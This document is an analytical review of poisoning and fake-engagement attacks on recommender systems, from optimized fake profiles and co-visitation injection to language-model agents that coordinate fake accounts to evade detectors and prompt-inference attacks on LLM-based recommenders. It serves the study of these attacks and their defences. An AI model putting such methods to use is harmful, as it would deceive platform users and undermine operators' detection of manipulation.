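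Tang and colleagues also concluded that unpopular items are harder to promote. This seems to contradict Lam and Riedl, who found items with few ratings easier to attack, but the result depends on whether the gain is measured relative to the starting value or in users reached. The attack on WRMF raised the hit ratio for the least popular half of venues from 0.0005 to 0.018, about 37 times the starting value. The hit ratio for popular venues rose to only 1.4 times its starting value, but the gain in users reached was larger.

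### Graph-based and neural recommenders

The outer problem stays the same for other kinds of recommender, but the route from fake ratings to recommendations changes. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked systems of a type that eBay and Huawei's app store have used. These draw a graph with a link between each user and each item the user has rated, weighted by the rating. To make recommendations for user $u$, the system simulates a random walk along the links that jumps back to $u$ with probability $c$ at each step. The long-run share of time spent at each point solves

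$$p_u = (1-c)\,Q\,p_u + c\,e_u$$

where $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving between points and $e_u$ is 1 at $u$ and 0 elsewhere. The system recommends the unrated items with the largest shares. A fake user is a junction in this graph, which can carry a walk from a filler to the target. The attacker therefore optimizes the weights of the fake user's links so that the target's share beats those of the items in real users' lists.

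In 2018, with an attack size of 1%, this attack made an unpopular item appear in about 580 times as many top tens. The multiple is so large because the item started in almost none. In a comparison on an unpopular item, the attack reached a hit ratio of 0.4%, compared with 0.0% for an older attack. In the 2020 influence-function paper's rerun, the attack worked much better on random target items, raising HR@10 on Yelp from 0.002 to 0.27 at the same attack size.

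Neural recommenders take longer to train than matrix factorization and lack its convenient equations. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), Huang, Mu and colleagues attacked a model that feeds the user and item vectors through a neural network as well as taking their inner product. They trained a surrogate, which they call a poison model, to behave like an already compromised recommender. They then used its predicted scores for a fake user to guide the choice of fillers.

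The effects were modest for an attack size of 5%. On MovieLens-1M, a dataset of a million ratings by about 6,000 users, random targets reached a hit ratio of 0.0099, about 1.2 times that of the best earlier attack. The hit ratio fell only to 0.0092 when the attacker knew 30% of the ratings. On the much smaller MovieLens-100K, the attack still showed random targets to about 5.5 times as many users when the attacker didn't know the network's structure.

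### Why attacks weaken on another model

An outside attacker rarely knows which model the operator trains. Fake profiles optimized against a surrogate can still work, since models that learn from the same clicks pick up many of the same patterns. However, the optimization also fits the profiles to details of the surrogate, such as how it weights missing clicks, so they have less effect on a victim model without those details.

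Tang and colleagues faulted earlier studies for testing attacks only on the model they were designed for. This wasn't quite fair, because the 2018 graph attack had also worked on matrix factorization. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (April 2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues used MovieLens-1M to measure how much Tang and colleagues' own attack weakened on other models. With WRMF as the surrogate, the attack raised the targets' HR@10 by 32% on WRMF itself. The gain was 16% on BPR, which learns to rank clicked items above unclicked ones, and 22% and 18% on LightGCN and SGL, which pass information along the graph of users and items. Using LightGCN, a more sophisticated surrogate, strengthened the attack on LightGCN but weakened it on WRMF and BPR.

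Their answer is to optimize against the least favourable model in the surrogate's neighbourhood instead of the surrogate itself. If $A$ is the attack loss, which is low when the attack succeeds, the new problem is

$$\min_{\hat X}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; A(\theta^*+\delta)$$

with $\theta^*$ again the result of training on real and fake data. In each round, the attacker trains the surrogate as before, then shifts its parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that hurts the attack most, and computes the gradient for the fake profiles there. This favours profiles that keep working when the parameters change somewhat. It added about 4% to the running time of Tang and colleagues' attack.

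Xie and colleagues prove that the method limits the attack loss on a victim whose parameters lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. This assumption is strong because rotating all the vectors of a factorization together can change the parameters a lot without changing any prediction, so even two copies of the same model may not lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

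These experiments used an attack size of 1% on MovieLens-1M, which is 60 fake users, with up to 38 clicks each. The table gives the share of real users who saw at least one of five target films in their top 20, averaged over ten runs. SimGCL is another graph-based model.

| Victim | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the sharpness step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0783 |
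| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0434 |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0642 |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0229 |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0234 |

The sharpness step helped in every case, most on BPR and LightGCN. On BPR, it raised the hit ratio 30% above that of the older attack (the paper's figure of 48% is relative to no attack). The 60 fake users got the five films recommended to about 84 additional people on BPR, compared with about 24 under the older attack. The random template had almost no effect, with a hit ratio of 0.0296.

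Xie and colleagues repeated the test with three defences: PCA, which removes suspected fake users; APT, which adds protective fake users; and PamaCF, a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's vectors to make it more robust. These results are for the top 10.

| Victim and attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, older attack | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0113 | 0.0119 |
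| BPR, with the sharpness step | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |
| LightGCN, older attack | 0.0186 | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| LightGCN, with the sharpness step | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |

Every defence reduced the hit ratio, but the new attack did better against each defended model than the older attack did with no defence. Judging from the percentage gains above, the hit ratios before any attack were around 0.011 for BPR and 0.015 for LightGCN. If so, PamaCF, the strongest of the three defences here, removed slightly less than half of the new attack's gain.

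An attacker who can query the live system may not need a surrogate, and can instead learn from the system's outputs, for example with reinforcement learning or a language model.

### Promoting an item through another item

Even 1% of the accounts on a large platform is a lot. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) tries to use fewer fake accounts by promoting the target through a second item, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants to sell an obscure novel to people who have shown no interest in anything like it. Getting the novel directly into their recommendation lists is difficult, but another book may already be close to appearing there. The fake users click on both books so that the recommender learns to associate them, and the rest of each fake profile promotes the pair.

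To find the trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimization for each candidate item on a WRMF surrogate and picks the item whose attack loss falls most. The main optimization then gives equal weight to promoting the trigger and the target. Trying all 20,679 items in a dataset of Amazon books took almost three and a half hours, but trying only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

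On the Amazon books data, the attacker aimed at a group of users with similar tastes. With ten fake users (an attack size of 0.1%) and WRMF as the victim, the indirect attack put the target item in the top 20 for 1.14% of the group, while Tang and colleagues' direct attack reached nobody. With five fake users (0.05%), the smallest attack size in the study, the indirect attack still reached 0.38%. That is apparently four people, since all the percentages for this experiment are multiples of 1/1,050.

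Other results at 0.05% are less convincing. On MovieLens-1M, this attack size is a single fake user. The hit ratio on WRMF rose from 5.8% to 6.2%, but without an attack it already varied between 5.4% and 5.8% across experiments. Mao and colleagues also targeted randomly chosen users of the book dataset over repeated runs. The indirect attack reached 0.19% of them and the direct attack 0.15%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

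IndirectAD states that earlier attacks typically needed fake users equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. But the Yelp experiment in 2020 reached a hit ratio of 0.064 with 0.3%, though its attacker knew everything about the victim, whereas IndirectAD's attacker worked from half of the data.

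## Attackers that learn from the recommender's answers

The optimized attacks above use at least some of the platform's data. An attacker who has none can open accounts, see what the service recommends to them, and adjust their activity in response. The poisoning results below all come from offline tests or simulations. One team also collected recommendations from live sites but did not try to change them.

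### Imitating real users

AUSH (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) produces more realistic profiles than the templates do. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator creates fake profiles, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for profiles that the discriminator classifies as real, so the fakes gradually reproduce the patterns in real ratings.

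This teaches the attacker how real users behave, but not how the recommender responds. AUSH also needs real profiles as templates for the fake ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues object in *Reverse Attack* (2021) that real profiles are hard for an outsider to get and that using them raises privacy problems.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, reran AUSH against a matrix factorization model trained on MovieLens-100K. AUSH put an unpopular film in the top ten of 1.06% of test users, compared with 0.62% for the bandwagon template and 0.41% for the random one. The attacker has to retrain AUSH's network for every new target.

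### Learning by trial and error

PoisonRec (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the recommender's answers to train an attack by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Each action is choosing the next item for a fake user to click, and the reward is how often the service then recommends the target item.

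A made-up case shows the principle. Each fake user clicks on the target and on either cookbook A or thriller B. The program picks A with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, and $h$ starts at 0, so both are equally likely. The attacker tries each option once and checks 20 observation accounts after the recommender has retrained. The target appears for 6 of them after the clicks on A and for 2 after the clicks on B, an average reward $b$ of 4. A standard update for a trial with action $a$ and reward $R$ is

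$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(R-b)\,\frac{\partial \log P(a)}{\partial h}$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of the action and $\eta$ the step size. The derivative is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With $\eta = 0.2$, the trial of A adds 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2 to $h$, and the trial of B adds 0.2 × (−2) × (−0.5) = 0.2. The program now picks A with a probability of 0.60. It has improved without knowing anything about the model.

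Real catalogues have thousands of items, so trying them all would take too long. PoisonRec arranges the items in a binary tree and turns each choice into a series of left-or-right decisions. Twelve decisions are enough to pick one of 4,096 items.

A bigger problem is that the attacker must wait for the operator to retrain the recommender before getting each reward. The attacker must also know how often the service recommends certain items, and Zhang and colleagues note that outsiders rarely know this. LOKI, another attack from 2020, instead trains its program against a local simulator of the recommender. Trials then require only computing time, but the attacker again depends on how well fake profiles developed on the simulator work against the real system.

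### Copying the recommender through its lists

*Reverse Attack* builds its surrogate model using only the site's recommendations. On sites that list similar items next to each product, a crawler starts at a random item, records its list, moves to one of the items on it and repeats. On sites with only personal recommendations, the attacker rates random items from its own accounts and records what the site recommends to them.

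The surrogate gives each item a vector $v$ and places items that the site recommends together close to each other. A simplified version of its training loss is

$$\sum \max\big(0,\; m + \|v_i - v_j\|^2 - \|v_i - v_k\|^2\big)$$

where the site recommends item $j$ alongside item $i$ but doesn't recommend item $k$. The loss is zero once $k$ is farther from $i$ than $j$ is, by a margin set by $m$. The full version also uses the order of the list and any ratings the attacker's accounts gave.

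The attacker then works out how the vectors would have to move for the targets to be close to many other items, and uses this to find which pairs of items should occur together more often. The fake users supply those pairs. For sites that log clicks, each fake user gets ten pairs and 30 popular items as filler.

Zhang and colleagues collected lists from four live services, at no more than four requests a minute, and measured how much of each site's top five the surrogate reproduced.

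| Site | Items collected | Share of the catalogue | Top-five match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 25% | 97% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 7.6% | 83% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 0.1% | 81% |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 0.014% | 75% |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | not stated | 73% |

Across all the list lengths tested, the match ranged from 50% (Amazon's top 20) to 97%. However, the test items came from the collected data, and for Manhattan they were the entire collection, so the surrogate had probably trained on many of the lists it had to reproduce. The test shows that an outsider with few resources can record and compress part of a live site's item similarities, but not that fake clicks would change them.

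For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues ran the poisoning itself only on public datasets. The next table gives the share of top-ten places that the attacker's target items filled when the victim was a matrix factorization model trained on MovieLens-100K. This differs from the usual hit ratio, which counts users.

| Attack | Attack size 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | 0.91% | 0.94% | 3.85% |
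| Bandwagon template | 1.27% | 1.52% | 12.42% |
| *Reverse Attack* | 2.01% | 2.62% | 25.42% |
| 2016 gradient attack, full knowledge | 3.57% | 4.82% | 30.58% |

With no access to the data or the algorithm, *Reverse Attack* was more than half as effective as the gradient attack at 1% and about five-sixths as effective at 5%. The paper's introduction presents the method as better than attacks with full knowledge, but it was not better in this comparison.

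Small categories seem to be the realistic target. Zhang and colleagues attacked the blues section of an Amazon music dataset, which has 3,205 items and 6,772 users. With 100 fake users, the target items filled 43% of the top-ten places. Items in the section have only about three ratings each, which makes them easy to attack.

### Language models as fake users

Newer attacks use language models to run the fake accounts. AgentSA (2026) gives each account its own agent, which rewrites the profile until it passes a check. AgentAttack (2026) uses a language model to choose from profiles that older attacks generated in advance. In both attacks the accounts act largely independently, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that this leaves repeated patterns for a detector to find.

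Their own system, AGAS (September 2026), adds a coordinator that manages the accounts as a group over several rounds. It gives each worker one of four roles:

- A profiler rates ordinary items to find out how the recommender reacts.
- A camouflageur does the same to build up a normal-looking history.
- A sniper promotes the target, either directly or through items that link it to suitable users.
- An inactive worker does nothing for a round.

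After each round, the coordinator checks how the target's rank has moved and whether the platform still seems to be counting the group's actions, then reassigns the roles. If the rank stalls, it can try a different approach, and if the platform appears to be discounting the accounts, it can slow down or rest the most conspicuous ones. Removing the rules for slowing down, cleaning up profiles or replacing workers weakened the attack about as much as removing the main push.

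The attacker sees only the recommendation lists that its own accounts receive, usually accounts that haven't rated the target item. After the attack, the experimenters train the victim recommender from scratch twice, once on the clean data and once with all the fake profiles added. They then compare the results for real test users, whom the attacker never queries.

This protocol makes the attacker's work easier than it would be on a real platform in two ways. First, AGAS guides its attack by the target item's average rank, but an ordinary list of ten or twenty items would not show whether an unpopular item had risen from 900th to 400th. Second, the attack takes up to 18 rounds of feedback. Nguyen and colleagues report a running time of about 24 minutes, but if a service retrained once a day, 18 rounds would take more than two weeks.

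The published table multiplies hit ratios by 1,000, so an entry of 40.0 means 4.0% of test users. These are the results for unpopular items, converted to percentages. GMF is a neural version of matrix factorization.

| Dataset and victim | No attack | Best earlier attack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, matrix factorization | 0.18% | 1.36% | 4.00% |
| MovieLens-1M, GMF | 0.09% | 0.88% | 2.26% |
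| Amazon, matrix factorization | 0.04% | 0.58% | 1.61% |
| Netflix, matrix factorization | 0.06% | 0.63% | 1.82% |

If all 943 users of MovieLens-100K were test users, the attack increased the number of users with the film on their lists from about two to about 38, compared with 13 for the best earlier attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave every attack the same number of fake users but do not state the attack size for these results. In a separate scaling experiment, they varied the attack size from 0.5% to 3.0%.

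AGAS's lead over the earlier attacks is much smaller in the paper's test of different language models. With Claude Opus 4.5 running the agents, AGAS reached 4.15% and AgentAttack 3.52%, so AGAS's result was 18% higher rather than nearly three times as high. Even with Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, AgentAttack reached 1.86%, more than on any dataset in the main comparison. The paper doesn't specify the dataset or victim used in this test, so the two sets of results may not be comparable. Still, some of AGAS's apparent advantage may come from how the older attacks were run.

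### What the detector results imply

Nguyen and colleagues also tested five detectors of fake profiles. The usual measure of a detector's performance is the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of fake users that the detector flags) and precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake). For one detector based on profile statistics, F1 on MovieLens-100K was between 0.89 and 0.92 against PoisonRec, AgentSA and AgentAttack, but only 0.35 against AGAS. The other four detectors did about as badly against AGAS.

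The accuracy figures are strange, though. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the detector classifies correctly, and against AGAS it was 0.385. If fake users are 3% of the accounts, a detector that flags nobody is already 97% accurate. The mix of accounts behind the reported figure can be worked out. Let $f$ be the share of fake users in the test. The detector misses $(1-r)f$ of all accounts and wrongly flags $rf(1/p-1)$, so

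$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - f\left(1 - 2r + \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

For AGAS, recall is $r = 0.345$ and precision is $p = 0.360$, which gives $f = 0.615/1.268 = 0.48$, so nearly half the accounts in the test must have been fake. With an attack size of 3%, the same precision and recall would have given an accuracy of about 96%.

The formula gives a different mix for the earlier attacks, with fake users making up 34% to 36% of accounts. If the budgets had been equal, this share should have been the same for every attack. The figures also imply that the detector flagged about 58% of real users in the AGAS test, compared with 5% to 7% in the others. The detector did worse than guessing in the AGAS test because it flagged real users more often than fake ones.

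The detectors may have been scored on a specially assembled sample, or the figures may not all come from the same test. Either way, an operator can't use them to estimate how many AGAS accounts a detector would catch when one account in a hundred is fake. The direction of the result is plausible, because AGAS varies the behaviour these detectors look for.

### Recommenders that read text

Some recommenders also learn from reviews, which gives fake users another way to influence them. R-Trojan (2023) added review text to its fake profiles, and AgentSA's agents write reviews as well as ratings. A recommender built on a language model may receive a user's history as a list of titles, with an instruction to name the next item, so the wording of a product page can affect the product's rank.

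In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a recommender built on a language model without knowing its model or its prompt. Their attacker sees 20% of the interactions and can make a limited number of queries. A language model proposes prompts that might explain the observed behaviour, and the attacker keeps the best ones, combines and alters them, and tests again. The attacker then uses the best prompt in a surrogate, a smaller language model trained partly on the victim's answers.

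The attacker then changes the target's title from "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The attacker also adds fake users, numbering 2% of the real ones, whose histories begin with a popular item and continue like those of real users, with the target among the possible next items.

Zhao and colleagues' attack needs very little access, but it had very little effect in their simulation. They measured how often five of the least popular items reached users' lists. On an Amazon beauty dataset with 40,226 users, HR@10 rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. That is an increase from about four users to about 16, which they describe as a 3.9-fold improvement, and it took some 800 fake accounts. Misspelling "Eyebrow" in the product title and adding random fake users reached about 13 users. On a Goodreads dataset, the targets never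 entered anyone's top ten.

*Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies an experimental kind of recommender in which every user and item has a memory written in ordinary language. After each interaction, a language model rewrites the memories of the user and the item involved, so text can spread from a user to an item and on to the next user without retraining.

To test this, they added one artificial user whose memory contained four unusual phrases, and removed it after one round. Four rounds later, 38% of the 100 real users had at least one of the phrases in their memories, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user. The experiment shows how far text can spread once it is in the system, but not how easily an attacker could get it there, because a real attacker could not write into a memory this way.

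The VirusCascade attack uses only actions a seller could take. The seller rewrites the target's description around the reasons people like popular products, and five fake users each have up to six interactions that lead from popular items to the target. In one test on CDs, the full attack put the target in the top 20 for 37% of real users, compared with 7% for the fake users alone and 13% for the new description with random fake histories. Human readers suspected manipulation in 22% of the rewritten descriptions and 19% of the originals.

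Across three recommenders and two datasets, the attack put the target in the top 20 for an average of 38% of users, compared with 20% for the best older attack in each case. These figures look high because the recommender ranked only 100 candidates per user. If the target was always among them, a random order would put it in the top 20 for 20% of users. Hao and colleagues do not report the target's exposure without an attack, so the size of the increase is unknown. It was probably large on the CD data, where most older attacks left the target well below the 20% expected by chance.

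The effect also weakened in larger groups. On the CD data, five fake users reached an average of 46% of 100 real users, but only 12% of 500. The number of people reached still rose, from 46 to about 62, but the 12% share is below what a random order would give.

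## Fake views, likes and votes aimed at ranking lists

A most-viewed chart or a front page sorted by votes is a simpler target than a personalized recommender, because every account's action counts the same and every visitor sees the same list. Attackers usually manipulate such lists with fake engagement, meaning staged views, likes, votes, plays or follows. Researchers have tested this on live services, mostly between 2013 and 2020. In these tests, "success" could mean only that the service counted the fake actions, that an item moved in one person's list, or that it moved in everyone's.

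### From actions to rank

The simplest ranking sorts items by their number of views, likes or votes. To overtake the item above, an attacker needs one more fake action than the gap between the two counts.

Plain totals favour old items, so trending lists also take age into account. Reddit's ranking code, which was public until 2017, gave a post with $s$ more upvotes than downvotes the score

$$h = \log_{10} s + \frac{t}{45{,}000}$$

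where $t$ is the time of posting in seconds, counted from a fixed date. Newer posts start with a higher score, and ten times as many net votes make up for 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. Because of the logarithm, early votes matter most. Raising a post from 10 net votes to 100 takes 90 fake votes and has the same effect as posting it 12.5 hours later. Raising another from 1,000 to 10,000 has the same effect but takes 9,000. Demotion is cheaper still, since nine fake downvotes take a post from 10 net votes to 1 and cost it the same 12.5 hours.

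Other trending scores give each action less weight as it ages, so an attacker must keep adding fake actions to maintain a score. If a vote's weight halves every six hours, holding a score of 1,000 with fake votes alone takes about 116 votes an hour (1,000 × ln 2 / 6).

"People also viewed" lists rank items by co-visitation, meaning how often the same person views two items in one session. Let $n_{AB}$ be the number of joint views of items A and B, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ their total views. A popular item has joint views with nearly everything, so services correct for popularity. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, use the similarity

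$$s_{AB} = \frac{n_{AB}}{v_A\,v_B}$$

A's page then lists the items most similar to A, leaving out any whose total views fall below a popularity threshold.

### A small co-visitation attack

Suppose an attacker wants item B to appear on A's page. B has 200 views, none of them joint with A. The last place on A's list belongs to item C, which has 5,000 views, 100 of them joint with A. The attacker adds $m$ fake sessions that view A and then B. Each session also adds a view to A, but $v_A$ appears in the similarity of every item on A's list and cancels out. B overtakes C when

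$$\frac{m}{200+m} > \frac{100}{5{,}000} = 0.02$$

Five fake sessions are enough, since 5/205 is 0.024.

Suppose A is ten times as popular, so that 1,000 of C's 5,000 views are joint with A. The right-hand side becomes 0.2, and B needs 51 fake sessions. A's list is easier to change when A is less popular, because the items already on the list have weaker links to A.

The correction for popularity helps the attacker here. If the service ranked items by raw joint views, B would need 101 sessions in the first case and 1,001 in the second. With the correction, an obscure B also takes fewer sessions to promote than a well-known one. If B had started with 10,000 views, overtaking C on the less popular page would have taken 205 sessions instead of five. The threshold limits this advantage. If it were 1,000 views, the attacker would have to supply 800 more views of B before B could appear on any list.

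An attacker with a limited number of fake sessions has to decide which pages to attack. Yang and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem, in which the attacker maximizes the chance that a random visitor will see the target. YouTube shows each video's views, but other services publish only the lists, so the attacker has to estimate the missing numbers. The attacker can upload a new item and add joint views with an existing item A until the new item appears on A's page. The number of joint views needed gives a rough estimate of how strong the existing links are. Yang and colleagues suggest that services make such estimates harder by rounding the popularity figures they display, so that 3,827 views becomes "2,000+", and that they ignore joint views from visitors who aren't logged in.

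The offline attack by Mao and colleagues uses the same principle, with fake users clicking on a target item and a better-placed trigger item together.

### From a higher rank to real attention

Fake votes could attract real users because people may copy what others seem to like or click on whatever is near the top of the list.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how a post's position and its vote and comment counts affect whether people choose to read it. The 585 participants looked at screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and picked the posts they wanted to read. Different participants saw the same ten posts in different positions, with or without the counts. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 cut its odds of being picked by about 40%, although participants rarely named position as a reason. Showing the counts had no significant effect, but participants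 may have learned little from them because every post had already reached the popular feed.

Older experiments did find that displayed popularity influences users. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen new comments on a news site a single extra upvote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. An extra downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity ranking in an experimental music market. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs recovered. Fake early popularity therefore seems to help an item most when it is similar in quality to its rivals.

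The service logs the real attention that fake votes attract as ordinary data. Suppose a post has 10 real votes and 90 fake ones, and its higher position puts it in front of 10,000 more people, 1% of whom upvote it. The post now has 110 real votes. Even if the operator deletes all the fake ones, the post still has more votes than the 100 it had when the attack began to work.

On a personalized feed, the recommender also learns from users' responses. The best evidence comes from an experiment that a large Chinese short-video platform ran on its own users in 2022. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the data in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Over eight days, the platform slightly raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one of these videos appeared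 in their feed. Users see about 400 videos a day, so the boost changed at most one in 400 recommendations.

The treated group used the app 2.18% more than the control group that week, and 14.75% more at night. After the campaign, total use remained 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six more weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The share of videos about games was also about 4% larger in the treated group's feeds than in the control group's.

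Luo and colleagues argue that the boost showed people content the recommender had been undersupplying, and that the recommender learned from their responses. The lasting change in the feeds supports this. However, treated users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that the users had changed. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the figures imply that night use nearly doubled among the people the boost reached. No fake users took part, and the platform chose the videos. The experiment is evidence for the second stage of an attack, in which a brief change of rank has lasting effects, but it doesn't show that fake accounts could cause that change of rank.

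### Live tests of recommendations

In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues polluted real people's histories instead of creating fake users. Hidden code on the attacker's web page made a visitor's browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon, which recorded them as the visitor's own views or searches. Services can block such forged requests by requiring a token that only their own pages supply.

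Researchers promoted 100 YouTube channels drawn at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers. For each channel, they injected views of related videos into a new account and then opened 114 test videos. The promoted channel appeared beside every one. The attack also worked fully for 14 of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories. To promote a new video, the researchers had volunteers watch it right after another new video, and about 65 joint views were enough to link the two.

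On Google, injected searches moved 371 of 846 first-page results higher (44%) and brought 358 of 1,290 results from the second or third page onto the first (28%). These effects lasted for four searches or ten minutes at most. A version designed to last longer moved 17% of first-page results higher and brought fewer than 1% of the others onto the first page. On Amazon, the attack put about 78% of 3,200 best-selling products into the victim's recommendations, but it worked less well for obscure products, which had few links to others.

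These success rates are high because the attacks changed only what the victim saw. An attacker using this method would have to get every person they wanted to reach to visit the page.

Yang and colleagues targeted the lists that all visitors see by inserting fake joint views on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They checked the lists after two or three days and repeated the process for about three weeks. They concluded that such attacks are feasible on real services.

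*Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives success rates for a similar attack. The researchers chose pairs of similar items in which one item, the target, did not yet appear on the other's page. For a week, a program repeatedly visited both items in the same session, without logging in and with changing IP addresses. The table shows how many targets then appeared on the other item's page for all visitors, and how popular those pages were.

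| Service | Pairs tried | Targets that appeared | Average popularity, all pages tried | Average popularity, pages that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 50 | 41 | 18.24 million downloads | 14.29 million downloads |
| Taobao | 50 | 15 | 2.4 sales | 0.8 sales |
| YouTube | 100 | 7 | 2.43 million views | 75,700 views |
| Yelp | 50 | 0 | 257 reviews | none |

The YouTube result fits the worked example, since the pages that changed were far less popular than average. But the pattern is uncertain because there were only seven successes, and popularity made little difference on 360 App Market, a Chinese app store. Some of the targets might also have appeared without the attack, since "also viewed" lists change all the time and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose similar items. They describe no comparison group of pairs that they did not attack.

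Likes and comments worked better than views on YouTube. Nine accounts liked both videos in each of another 100 pairs and left short comments such as "I like it." As a result, 15 targets appeared to everyone on the other video's page, and those pages averaged 3 million views. Likes and comments from logged-in accounts may count for more than anonymous views, but such accounts are harder to obtain in large numbers.

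When the program was logged in while viewing the pairs, an average of 68% of the YouTube targets appeared in the recommendations of the accounts it used. As in Xing and colleagues' tests, changing one user's recommendations was much easier than changing everyone's.

### Live tests of view counts

A fake view can affect a ranking only if the service counts it. Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, uploaded their own videos to five services and used a program to view them. The program first generated 100 to 500 views a day from a single IP address, far more than a real person would produce. Vimeo, Myvideo.de and TV UOL caught fewer than 5% of these views. Dailymotion counted nearly all of them at 100 a day and 85% at 500, while YouTube discarded them.

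YouTube's defence depended heavily on the IP address. It counted every view up to eight a day from one address to one video, fewer and fewer beyond that, and none above 30. Spreading views across addresses got round this limit. When 10 to 40 addresses were used to play a video three times a day each, YouTube counted more than 73% of the views. It also wrongly rejected between 2% and 10% of real views in two tests with human viewers.

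In a test with 20 fake views a day, YouTube counted 7% of them in its public total but 82% in its count of views with advertisements. A platform operator can therefore remove fake views from public totals and still charge advertisers for them.

Marciel and colleagues did not measure whether the surviving views led YouTube to recommend the videos more often. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022) calls for research on whether fake views can make a video successful or manipulate the cycle of attention on YouTube.

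*A View into YouTube View Fraud* (Kuchhal and Li, 2022) is an observational study of a scheme on 123Movies, a pirate streaming site whose visitors had to watch at least 30 seconds of a YouTube video before their film would start. The viewers were real people, which makes such views harder to detect, but they hadn't chosen the videos. Over nine months, Kuchhal and Li collected roughly 280,000 videos from the three services that supplied the site and tracked the view counts of about 150,000 of them.

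Kuchhal and Li assessed the effect on some 22,000 videos they had seen enter the scheme. Most gained views in the first few days, sometimes thousands. Within a week, the median video had fewer views than at the first measurement. Over the whole period, the median change was 0 for one service, +232 for another and −136 for the third. They say that most videos eventually lost a substantial number of views, but the medians show that only one of the three services had more than half its videos lose views.

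Despite these losses, the videos may have ended up no worse off than before the scheme. The first measurement could come up to 12 hours after the promotion began, and Kuchhal and Li suspect that many videos had already gained about a thousand views by then. YouTube's later removal of those views would look like a loss. A small share of videos grew considerably, either because YouTube missed the fake views or because the videos attracted real viewers. Kuchhal and Li could not tell fake views from real ones and say they can't establish cause and effect.

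YouTube took down nearly 8% of the videos promoted through one service and under 5% of those promoted through the others. Most channels promoted a single video and did not come back, which suggests that the buyers were disappointed.

### Twitter, Romania and the AI leaderboards

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. Readers noticed that blocks, mutes, reports and unfollows lowered an account's reputation score, which affected how widely its posts spread. A group could coordinate these actions to suppress someone else's account. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this as CVE-2023-29218 and states that people exploited it in March and April 2023. The code makes the mechanism credible, but the entry doesn't include how far any account's reach fell. An attack would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary unpopularity, since people also block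 accounts they dislike.

The Romanian case had much larger consequences. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote after a campaign centred on TikTok. Intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on December 4 described payments to influencers and a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. On December 17, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok, partly over whether the company had properly managed the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender.

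The declassified documents are evidence of coordinated activity, and Georgescu's videos certainly reached a huge audience, but this doesn't show how much of that audience was due to the coordinated accounts. Paid influencers and real supporters were promoting him at the same time, and their activity fed into the same recommender. Estimating the accounts' contribution would require TikTok's logs and a rerun of the ranking without those accounts. Even then, it would be unclear how many viewers changed their vote. The court's decision on whether the election could stand did not settle these questions about cause.

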